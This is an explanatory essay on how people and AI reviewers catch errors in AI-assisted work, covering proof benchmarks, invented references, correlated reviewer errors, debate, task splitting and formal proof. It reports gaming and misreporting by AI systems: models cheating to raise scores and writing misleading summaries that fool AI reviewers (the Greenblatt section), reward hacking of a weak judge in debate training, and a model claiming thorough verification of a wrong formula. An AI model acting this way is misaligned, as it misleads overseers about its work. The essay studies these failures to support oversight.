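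*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports how AI systems scored on ten problems. ProofCouncil got nine right and GPT-6 Astra got seven. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, got only three right but declined to answer five, so a mathematician who relied on it would have had five proofs to read, three of them correct. AI systems went from two correct proofs in the organisers' own February test to nine in October. That is very fast progress on proofs that each take two or three referees to check, although the problems and the scoring changed between rounds, so the scores don't give a precise rate of improvement.

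### False proofs under close reading

Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi ran a smaller experiment in *Gödel Test* (2025). They gave GPT-5 five simple unsolved problems in combinatorial optimization, their own field, along with one or two relevant papers for each, but withheld their conjectured answers. The model produced nearly correct solutions to the three easier problems and failed on the other two. One of those required combining ideas from two papers. On the other, the model proposed the algorithm Feldman and Karbasi had in mind but got the analysis wrong. The failed proofs looked plausible, and specialists had to read them in detail to find the errors.

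On the second problem in this experiment, GPT-5 derived a different bound from the one Feldman and Karbasi expected. They checked and found that the model's bound was valid and their conjecture was false. A reviewer who judged the work against the experts' expectation would have rejected a correct answer. GPT-5 is now well over a year old, so its failures are weak evidence of what current models can prove, but reviewers who rely on a mistaken expert can still make this error.

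In another case, AI checkers approved flawed proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system, trained from Nvidia's Nemotron models, that officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 30 points out of 42, one above the cutoff for a gold medal. The official human graders gave four of its proofs full marks and the other two one point out of seven each. The system's own panel of AI checkers had passed all six, and a separate jury of models also gave credit to the two bad ones. Olympiad graders know the problems thoroughly before they see any answers, an advantage that readers of new research seldom have.

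In a more ordinary case, described in *The AI Research Assistant*, Bui-Thanh (2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to extend two students' work on numerical integration. One of the models said it had done a thorough verification and gave a formula it called fully correct, but the formula was missing its factorials. Bui-Thanh caught the error by checking the formula, and a second AI gave the right one. Earlier, one of the models had declared a proof by the students rigorous and correct so cheerfully that Bui-Thanh became suspicious and asked it to go through the algebra step by step. The proof was correct. An AI had also found a real mistake in the students' work by trying their general formula on a particular case. The errors in this project took up only a few minutes each because Bui-Thanh was able to check the AI's work and did so.

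### References that don't exist

In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported finding about a hundred invented references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. They appeared in roughly 50 of the 4,841 accepted papers it scanned, or about 1%. Several expert reviewers had read each paper before the conference accepted it in September, and the invented references stood for about four months until GPTZero published its list.

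In July 2025 the Australian government published a review of a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The government had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for the report. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book by a colleague that he had never heard of and that was outside the colleague's field. The book didn't exist, nor did several other works in the references, and a quotation from a court judgment was invented. Newspapers reported the problem in August. In October the government published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee.

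Deloitte's staff and the Australian government department that commissioned the report had both passed it. Rudge was well placed to spot the fake book, but anybody could have discovered it was fake by searching for the title. That is about the easiest check there is, and it tests very little. The organisers of NeurIPS said that an invented reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper. The Australian department said that the substance and recommendations of the Deloitte report hadn't changed.

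Both statements may be true, but they are hard to interpret. If a recommendation stays the same after its sources are removed, either it was based on something else or nobody checked whether it still followed. An invented reference suggests that the writers didn't check their work closely, which is some reason to distrust their reasoning. But a report with accurate references could contain the same bad inference, and looking up the references online wouldn't reveal it.

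In a separate project, Bui-Thanh found that some of the papers an AI suggested didn't exist, and that others were real but didn't support what the AI said about them. Finding the second kind of error means reading the paper. A missing reference is harder still to notice. Castelvecchi reports that in the second round of First Proof, several AI solutions to one problem copied phrases from an earlier paper without citing it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the lack of citations "egregious".

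Publishers and consulting firms can now check every reference list with software. They will probably make invented references rare within a few years, because these errors are easy to spot and correct. Readers might then trust AI-assisted reports more, although the reports would have improved mainly in the part that was easiest to check.

### The cases nobody has found

People found these mistakes after anything from a few minutes to about four months. That range doesn't mean AI errors usually surface within months, because a collection of cases includes only errors that somebody has caught, so the slowest to surface are missing. The collection can show which checks worked and what had failed before them, but not how many other errors there are.

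The public record contains almost no known AI errors in company strategy. The Deloitte report is the closest of these cases to a strategy memo, and its references revealed the problem. AI may give good strategic advice, but firms also have little reason to announce that they followed bad advice, so the lack of known cases doesn't show that such errors are rare.

A more useful question is therefore whether directors would learn of such errors if they happened. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein considered a similar question about human experts in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the failures of expert judgment, while Klein studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick judgments are often excellent. They mostly agreed, although they had expected not to.

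Kahneman and Klein concluded that a person's intuitions deserve trust if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and chess players meet these conditions fairly well, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, however experienced they are. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of a judgment when they have had no chance to learn whether such judgments are right.

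People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he infected many of them. A milder version occurs in strategy when directors believe a memo that says Brazil is promising. They will send their best manager and a large budget there, and the good results will seem to confirm the memo.

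A mathematician who reads proofs for a living gets fairly good feedback, since colleagues eventually point out missed gaps. A director learns much less from the results of a strategy. Directors can also analyse a memo deliberately, rather than rely on the intuition Kahneman and Klein wrote about, but people also learn from outcomes which kinds of analysis work in a market.

### How many decisions would it take?

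Suppose a firm had perfect feedback, with each decision turning out clearly right or wrong and every result recorded accurately. The firm wants to know whether its AI adviser chooses between two options better than a coin toss would.

Say the adviser is right 55% of the time. The firm will accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The standard formula for the number of decisions it needs is:

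n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

In this formula, 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements, the square root measures how much the adviser's results vary by luck, and 0.05 is the gap between 55% and 50%. At ten major decisions a year, the firm would need 78 years. Better advisers are much easier to recognise:

| Adviser is right | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
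| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

An adviser who is right 55% of the time is still worth having. If each right decision gains the firm $1 million and each wrong one loses $1 million, the adviser earns the firm an average of $100,000 per decision, compared with zero for a coin flip. After 20 decisions, though, the adviser has a 59% chance of having been right more often than wrong, compared with 41% for the coin, so the directors couldn't tell from the results which one they had been following.

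Comparing two advisers takes even longer. If an old model is right 55% of the time and a new one 60%, the firm would need about 1,500 decisions from each to detect the improvement with the same reliability.

These numbers assume that the decisions are independent, meaning that one turning out well doesn't make the others more or less likely to. Real decisions are often related. If the firm opens in ten countries during the same recession, all ten openings may fail, and the directors will have learned little more than they would from one. Many of the adviser's memos could also share an error, such as assuming that sales in one country predict sales in another.

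### Scoring the memo later

The directors can judge a strategy memo by the predictions it implies, rather than as a single right or wrong decision. A memo about Brazil implies many predictions, for example about first-year sales, shipping costs and how competitors will respond. The directors can ask the AI to state these as probabilities, then score them after six months or a year. Twenty predictions per memo would give the firm 200 results a year instead of ten. These would be worth fewer than 200 independent results, but the firm would still learn much more from them than from its profits.

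The calculation limits what a single firm can learn from its own experience far more than it limits what an AI company could learn about its model. An AI company with thousands of business customers could collect 780 outcomes in one season if the customers agreed to report them.

There is also good evidence that AI can make useful forecasts. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On ForecastBench, a continually updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) averaged about 0.081 in October 2025. The best model then, GPT-4.5, scored about 0.101.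 The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around the end of 2026. In summer 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most human entrants.

Those models are far behind today's, so current ones are probably better forecasters.

This kind of scoring would probably expose the memo's mistake about Brazil. If the AI reasoned from Portugal when estimating the probability that first-year sales would reach a certain level, its forecast would be badly off. One bad forecast could be bad luck, but the same failure in several countries would suggest that the inference was wrong. Instead of waiting a year, the directors could open in one Brazilian city, ask for a forecast of the first three months' sales, and commit the rest of the money only if the forecast proved accurate.

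However, forecasts can only be scored if someone can settle the question, and usually no one can settle the most important claim in a strategy memo. If the memo recommends Brazil over the alternatives, forecasts about the rejected alternatives never resolve. An AI could have an excellent record on the questions that do resolve and still be consistently wrong about which option is best. To find that out, a firm has to try both options somewhere. A retailer can do this with two versions of a shop, but few companies can do it with a merger.

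## Can AI reviewers and formal proof catch what people miss?

A firm that can't wait a year for sales figures could ask a second AI to review the memo about Brazil before the directors see it. AI reviewers are cheap enough to read every line of a thousand reports, and they improve as the underlying models do. If they improve as quickly as the models whose work they check, detection rates could hold steady even as mistakes become subtler.

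*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a study from OpenAI, reports some evidence that AI reviewers can catch errors people miss. Reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then looked for anything ChatGPT had done to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and, when questioned, insisted there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. The reviewing model found that ChatGPT had relied on outdated sources.

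Some users seemed not to notice that anything was wrong. One asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, and ChatGPT did so. The reviewing model looked more closely because the message mentioned the user's distress, so it found the problem partly by luck.

On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 was better than OpenAI's earlier model o3 at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than the even earlier o1. All three are now old, so current models can probably do better. But the test can't show whether a model finds mistakes that experts miss, because experts supplied the labels. The method also relies on users' reactions, so if the directors liked the memo, there would be no sign of a mistake unless they later came back to ask why sales in Brazil were poor.

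### When reviewers share blind spots

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of the errors in a report. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss the same 20% and the second review adds nothing. For a correlation of ρ between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

0.04 + 0.16ρ

A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times as many missed errors as independent reviewers would leave.

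Recent measurements for leading models are about that high. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies in 400 pairs with known answers. The models come from three different companies and were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the actual number:

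n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

On 300 pairs from a dataset about safety, the same models were right only 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly worse than their average.

Adding AI judges doesn't help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, though independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

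That explanation is less plausible for legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

Better models seem to share more of their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models from different developers on multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models gave the same answer, right or wrong, beyond what their accuracy would predict, and found that this similarity rose with capability. It also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's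 answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They explain that a judge without an answer key relies on its own answer, so it marks a mistake correct if it would have made the same one. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither shows that capability itself causes the similarity in errors. Newer results from Hossain's team are consistent with these findings, since errors were much less correlated among small open models than among the leading ones.

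Asking one model repeatedly has a similar limit, as Wentworth argued against Shlegeris. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) divides a model's error on rough numerical estimates into a part that varies randomly between runs, which averaging removes, and a part that is the same in every run, which averaging does not remove. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

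AI reviewers that tend to make the same mistakes can still be useful as a panel. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge on it. Using a different family of models helped more than rewording the instructions to the same model.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The study was small and done by one person, who discarded some records of doubtful origin and couldn't verify others. If the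 figures are roughly right, even the mixed pair missed more than two-fifths of the errors.

### Agents that check their own work

A reviewer that can run a program has an advantage over one that can only read it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They recreated the computer's state at the moment each agent first had a complete solution, then ran the official grader on it and compared the result with the agent's own checks.

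The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time, without being instructed to. The first round of checks caught 61% of wrong solutions, and the agents then repaired 49% of those. When the checks found no problem, the solution was right only 52% of the time. These figures are approximate because other AI models classified the agents' checks, and their labels matched human labels on only 77% to 87% of a small sample.

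The strongest agents caught a smaller share of their own errors than some of the weakest. The small model Qwen3.5-9B got 88% of its first solutions wrong and caught 70% of those, while GPT-5.5 got 51% wrong and caught 50%. That means wrong solutions that passed the first checks made up 27% of Qwen's attempts and 26% of GPT-5.5's. Presumably GPT-5.5 had avoided the mistakes that are easy to catch, such as programs that don't run. GPT-5.5 still solved 79% of tasks, compared with Qwen's 27%, because it was much better at repairing the errors it found.

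Luo's team trained three smaller models on examples in which a stronger model checked and fixed the smaller model's first attempt. The training raised their success rates by 10 to 17 percentage points. The method relies on an official grader to select the successful examples, so developers couldn't apply it directly to strategy memos.

### Reviewers who believe the write-up

An agent can test a program by running it, but reviewers of less testable work often depend on the author's account of it. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, has seen AI authors mislead AI reviewers. In one project, several copies of a model worked separately on raising the same score, and Greenblatt asked another model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach scored so high because it was blatantly cheating. The merging model didn't flag this, and Greenblatt wasted time having it tune the combined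 version. When asked, the merging model immediately said that the approach was cheating.

Greenblatt finds a separate AI reviewer useful on fairly simple work but describes several recurring problems. If the model doing the work also briefs the reviewer, its instructions sometimes lead to a gentler review. Misleading write-ups occasionally fool a reviewer even when it has been told to look for the kind of cheating that occurred. Reviewers also accept excuses, such as a claim that the missing part is "future work". Runs in which the model cheats accomplish less but look better, so a reviewer's rating can be a surprisingly poor guide to a run's progress.

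These are one person's observations, but they suggest some easy precautions. Someone other than the author should brief the reviewer, tell it to ignore the author's descriptions, and name the kinds of cheating to look for. Naming them only helps with problems somebody has already thought of, such as whether Portuguese sales predict Brazilian ones, and directors who knew to ask that would have little need for the reviewer.

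### Debate

Debate is meant to find the objections that nobody thought to ask about. It is a form of scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising work that people couldn't judge unaided. The hope is that a judge who would never find a flaw can still recognise one when somebody points to it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it at Google DeepMind to train a model on mathematics problems:

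1. The model, playing "Alice", writes a solution.
2. The same model, playing "Bob", reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. In a longer version, Alice replies.
4. A weaker model reads everything and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
5. Alice scores the share of votes in her favour and Bob scores the rest. Training strengthens whatever scored well in each role.

For comparison, the team trained the model with the same judge but no Bob. Its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell while its score from the judge kept rising, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With Bob, accuracy reached about 75% and stayed near there. Training with an answer key reached 77%. Bob raised peak accuracy only slightly, but preventing the later decline is valuable because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

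Bob could fool the judge too. In early trials, Bob's critiques kept getting longer, and Bob won almost every debate because the judge was biased toward long answers. The researchers fixed this with a 150-word limit, which also prevents Bob from fully explaining a complicated flaw. The problem was easy to spot because Bob won so often. If Bob had misled the judge only occasionally, the researchers would have had trouble noticing without the answer key they used to measure accuracy.

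Debate also needs a critic that is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did much less of its own checking when it had a critic. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, so a firm could skip the rebuttals.

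In both of those experiments the judge was an AI. A person would probably have the final say on strategy memos or safety decisions, so it matters whether debate helps people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over claims about unfamiliar subjects, such as supersonic airliners. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy stayed at about 50%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance.

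The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief, so the rise shows that debate can correct mistaken beliefs. But people were still wrong more than 40% of the time after the debate, compared with 50% for guessing. A weighted vote among several people was more accurate, at 65.3%.

A critic reviewing the memo might object that Brazilian shoppers have different incomes and habits. The directors would then have to decide how much that matters, which is easier than noticing the problem themselves but still takes judgment about Brazil. If the critic shares the author's assumption, the directors won't hear the objection at all.

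### Splitting the task into parts

Another approach is to break a task into pieces small enough for people to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which GPT-5-mini splits a question into subtasks, answers each one and gives a confidence level for each answer. People answer the subtasks where its confidence is below 80%, and can overrule its answers to the rest. GPT-5-mini then combines all the answers into a final answer.

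The researchers tried this on 191 questions where the model was least confident. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required searching for facts. It didn't rise on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The researchers think the model had divided up the content of each conversation, so nobody considered whether a speaker was being deceptive. The exact gains are uncertain because there were so few questions of each type.

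People judge only the subtasks the model is unsure of, so the method depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. In the wider experiment, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Letting people decide the subtasks it was unsure of raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

For the memo, a model might list subtasks such as adding up Portuguese sales, finding Brazilian import duties and estimating shipping costs. People could check all of these and find nothing wrong. They would see the bad inference only if the model also listed "Do Portuguese sales predict Brazilian sales?" as a subtask. The directors can reduce this risk by writing their own list of subtasks before they read the model's.

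### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Coq, the author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and the accepted axioms. The kernel rejects a proof with a gap, however convincing a reader finds the argument. The check works equally well whether the author is a person or an AI.

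In an example from Luo and colleagues, an agent had to prove in Coq that n + m = m + n for all whole numbers from zero up. Coq's definition of addition makes 0 + m equal to m automatically, but m + 0 = m needs a proof. At one step, the agent tried to replace m with m + 0 on one side of an equation, but its command replaced m on both sides, leaving an extra zero. Coq rejected the proof and reported the line where it failed. The agent corrected the step, and Coq accepted the new version. A human reader might easily have missed the error, since everyone knows the theorem is true.

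When a proof assistant accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms, barring a bug in the kernel. But the statement may not match what people meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, but requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so a proof assistant would certify it. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

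Lean's conventions can cause subtler problems. Subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement that looks right to a mathematician may therefore mean something different in Lean. A theorem can also include assumptions that contradict each other, in which case it is true but applies to nothing. Someone who understands the subject has to read the statement and its definitions and compare them with the ordinary-language claim, as readers had to do for OpenAI's manuscripts.

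Comparing the formal statement with the original claim is usually far less work than reading the proof. AI reviewers can help, but if the model that reviews the statement resembles the one that wrote it, both may misread the claim in the same way.

Formal proof can't catch the memo's error either. Someone could assume that Brazilians buy whatever the Portuguese buy, combine that with the sales figures, and prove that the firm will make a profit. Lean would accept the proof, but the firm would still lose money because the assumption is wrong.

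### Which method for which task?

The methods that give the strongest assurance work on the fewest tasks. This table lists them from strongest to weakest:

| Method | Where it works best | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Mathematics, and software with an exact specification | Whether the formal statement says what they meant |
| AI reviewer that runs tests | Code, data analysis, spreadsheets | Whether the tests cover what matters |
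| Splitting into parts | Long documents, factual research | Whether the list of parts is complete |
| Debate | Disputed questions where a critic can state the flaw | Which side is right |
| Reading users' reactions | Work whose faults eventually bother someone | What caused the trouble |

The order of the lower rows is debatable, since nobody has compared all five methods on the same tasks. How much a method helps also depends on why the task is hard to check. If checking takes too much work, as with a huge spreadsheet or a long proof, the first two methods can remove most of that work. If experts disagree, debate can at least show the directors what the disagreement is about. If the result takes a long time to arrive, none of the methods shortens the wait.

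Many jobs need more than one method of checking. For a literature review, an AI reviewer can compare each summary with its source, and a critic with a search engine can look for omitted papers that contradict the review. People would still have to judge how much weight those papers deserve.

Assumptions that the author, the reviewers and the experts share are the hardest to catch. Adding more reviewers of the same kind won't help, but giving a reviewer new information might. The firm could give its AI critic sales records that the memo's author never saw, from other companies that expanded from Portugal to Brazil. If those companies did badly, even a critic that began with the same assumption would have a reason to question it.

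## Do undetected errors become rarer as models improve?

Whether a firm acts on fewer bad outputs after switching to a better model depends on how often the model is wrong (e), what share of its mistakes people catch (d), and how much of its work is hard to check. The first two give the undetected error rate, e(1 − d). The amount of hard-to-check work may rise after the switch, because people tend to trust a better model with harder work.

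Suppose an old model does 1,000 jobs for a firm, and 50 of them are hard to check. It makes undetected errors in 1% of the easily checked jobs and 20% of the others, so the firm acts on about 20 bad outputs. A new model halves both rates, which impresses the directors, so they let it do 400 hard-to-check jobs out of the next 1,000. The firm now acts on about 43 bad outputs, 3 from the easily checked jobs and 40 from the others. Undetected errors have more than doubled, although the new model is better at both kinds of work.

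Few figures exist on this mix of work, but it is fairly clear that it is shifting toward harder tasks. Anthropic recommends Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, for open-ended technical work and says the model can spend days on ambiguous problems. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, finds that models oversell and cheat most on tasks near the limit of what they can do. That limit moves as models improve. Tests on a fixed set of tasks can therefore show steady progress while users, who have moved on to harder tasks, notice much less improvement.

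### How often models fail

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, up from 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

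The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%. If clients had missed 5% of the early failures, 4.9% of all projects would have been undetected failures. That share would be higher now if clients missed more than about 8% of failures. While a model still fails at most of its work, a small drop in the detection rate can offset the effect of a very large gain in ability on the number of undetected failures.

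The judges can also miss flaws, and may then count a flawed project as a success. Missed flaws probably explain little of the rise, because the judges had a professional's work to compare with, but the index can't measure how often judges miss them.

### How well explanations expose mistakes

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell if its answer is right, which they call error verifiability. Raters judged each answer without the explanation and then with it. This sorts the answers into four groups:

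- wrong answers that raters accept without the explanation
- wrong answers that they reject without it
- right answers that they reject without it
- right answers that they accept without it

For each of the four groups, the researchers calculated how often raters who saw the explanation judged the answer correctly. The score is the average of these four shares, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time. But that rater scores only 0.5 on this measure, because they get 1 for each of the two groups of right answers and 0 for each of the two groups of wrong ones.

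The team tested seven models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, two in mathematics and three in general knowledge. The most accurate models tended to score lowest. On primary-school arithmetic problems, the small model Llama 3.1 8B got 77.9% right and scored 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 got 95.9% right and scored 0.569. Nearly all of the gap in scores came from wrong answers. Of the wrong answers that raters would have accepted without an explanation, Llama's explanations led them to reject 59.5%, and DeepSeek's only 7.3%.

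A low score doesn't necessarily mean more undetected errors, because a model with few errors has few to miss. Zhu and colleagues don't report the undetected error rate, but their figures put rough limits on it. For example, Grok-4 got 28.4% of the questions wrong on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Raters with explanations caught 7.3% of the wrong answers in one group and 19.8% in the other, so their overall detection rate was somewhere in between. Between 23% and 26% of all Grok-4's answers were therefore wrong and accepted. The same calculation for other models gives:

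| Test and model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 5–9% |
| Arithmetic, DeepSeek-V3 | 4.1% | 3–4% |
| MMLU, OLMo2 7B | 43.7% | 7–23% |
| MMLU, DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 12–16% |
| MMLU, Grok-4 | 28.4% | 23–26% |

Both columns show shares of all answers. In arithmetic, the more accurate model left fewer undetected errors, even though each of its errors was much harder to spot. On MMLU, Grok-4 made about a third fewer errors than the small model OLMo2, yet raters accepted at least as many of Grok-4's errors as of OLMo2's.

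The raters were three small, old AI models that probably had less factual knowledge than Grok-4. A rater can check the steps of an arithmetic problem without already having the answer, but it can't check a fact it hasn't learned. Stronger AI reviewers would presumably catch more errors.

There are other reasons for caution about the ranking. Qwen3 got 98% of the competition mathematics problems right, so its score of 0.516 there depends on about four wrong answers. Llama 4 Maverick got 90.3% right on the same test and had the best score, 0.833. The researchers also grouped Qwen3 with the leading models, although the version they tested has only 8 billion parameters, about as many as the small models.

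A strong model's remaining mistakes are also mostly on hard questions, which are harder for raters too, so the low scores may reflect the questions more than the explanations. This distinction matters to researchers studying whether capability itself makes explanations more misleading, but less to users, who have to deal with those mistakes either way.

### What training does to explanations

Comparing a model with earlier versions of itself is more informative because the questions stay the same and only the training changes, although each version gets different questions wrong. Zhu and colleagues followed two small models from raw pretraining to release. The change was clearest in Tulu 3.1 8B. After the model had learned to imitate good answers, raters who saw its explanations rejected 71.7% of the wrong arithmetic answers they would otherwise have accepted. After further training on preferences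 between pairs of answers, the share fell to 60.2%. The researchers suggest that preference training made all the model's explanations more fluent, which removed signs that an answer was wrong.

This was the largest drop in eight comparisons, which covered two models on four benchmarks. The share fell in six of the eight, and the average change across all eight was a drop of about four percentage points. By the time Tulu was released, its share had recovered to 65.6%.

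Zhu and colleagues conclude that training after pretraining leaves error verifiability flat or makes it worse, but in their tables the overall score was higher for the released model than for the raw one in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.13. The gain came mainly from raters getting better at recognising right answers. But when raters had correctly rejected a wrong answer without seeing its explanation, the released model's explanation led them to change their minds more often than the raw model's did, again in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 9 percentage points. Explanations seem to become more convincing in general after this training, which helps raters when the answer is right.

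Nineteen university students provided the only human check. They judged 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, and explanations didn't improve their accuracy, which was 83.6% without them and 80.9% with them. The AI raters' agreement with the students was about halfway between chance and perfect. The check didn't cover general knowledge, so the MMLU figures depend on AI raters alone.

### Rewriting an explanation

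The same team tried rewriting explanations without changing the answers. Making them simpler, more formal or more clearly structured didn't reliably help, and simplifying them made results worse in arithmetic. Rewriting the model's least confident answers to sound unsure didn't help much, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were right. Hedging every answer worked about as well as hedging only the least confident ones.

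Two methods did help, and both gave the reader new information. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares an answer with several alternatives, then rewrites the explanation to point out where they disagree. This raised all three small models' scores on both mathematics benchmarks by 0.02 to 0.08. It didn't reliably help with general knowledge, and on one benchmark it lowered Tulu's score by 0.07.

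For general knowledge, the researchers used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fact-check each claim in the explanation separately. The rewritten explanation included a note beside every claim that Sonnet 4.5 had marked as wrong or impossible to verify. This oracle-rephrase method raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09, but it needs a checker that knows more than the author, and there may not be one for the leading model's work.

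All of these questions have known answers, so the researchers could tell a helpful explanation from a misleading one. They couldn't have done this with work like the memo about Brazil.

### Training against errors that people miss

The strongest evidence that training for accuracy can make errors harder for people to see comes from *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of small models that answer questions about images. Mistakes about an image can be obvious, such as describing a cloudy sky as clear, or elusive, such as calling a boat wooden when its material is hard to make out.

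The researchers asked 65 volunteers to judge statements about images to find out which questions people find difficult. Five people judged each statement, with a limit of 20 seconds. The researchers then trained models in two ways. One method rewarded only correct answers. The other also penalised wrong answers, with larger penalties on questions that the volunteers had found difficult. The extra penalty for a question that 80% of volunteers had misjudged was four times as large as for one that 20% had misjudged. The penalties increased automatically whenever the model made too many errors of the kind people miss.

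Ten other people then looked for errors in 100 flawed image descriptions from each version of one model, without knowing which version had written them:

| Version | Accuracy | Errors people caught | Rough undetected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7% | 70.0% | 11.8% |
| Trained only for accuracy | 77.3% | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Trained with the extra penalties | 79.0% | 77.2% | 4.8% |

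The last column is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people missed. It is only a rough guide because the accuracy figures come from a set of questions and the detection figures from image descriptions. Accuracy-only training still seems to have reduced undetected errors somewhat, although it made each error harder to catch. The extra penalties roughly halved the remaining undetected errors without reducing this model's accuracy.

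This is encouraging, but ten people are too few to show how large the effect is, and the experiment leaves out any errors the researchers also missed.

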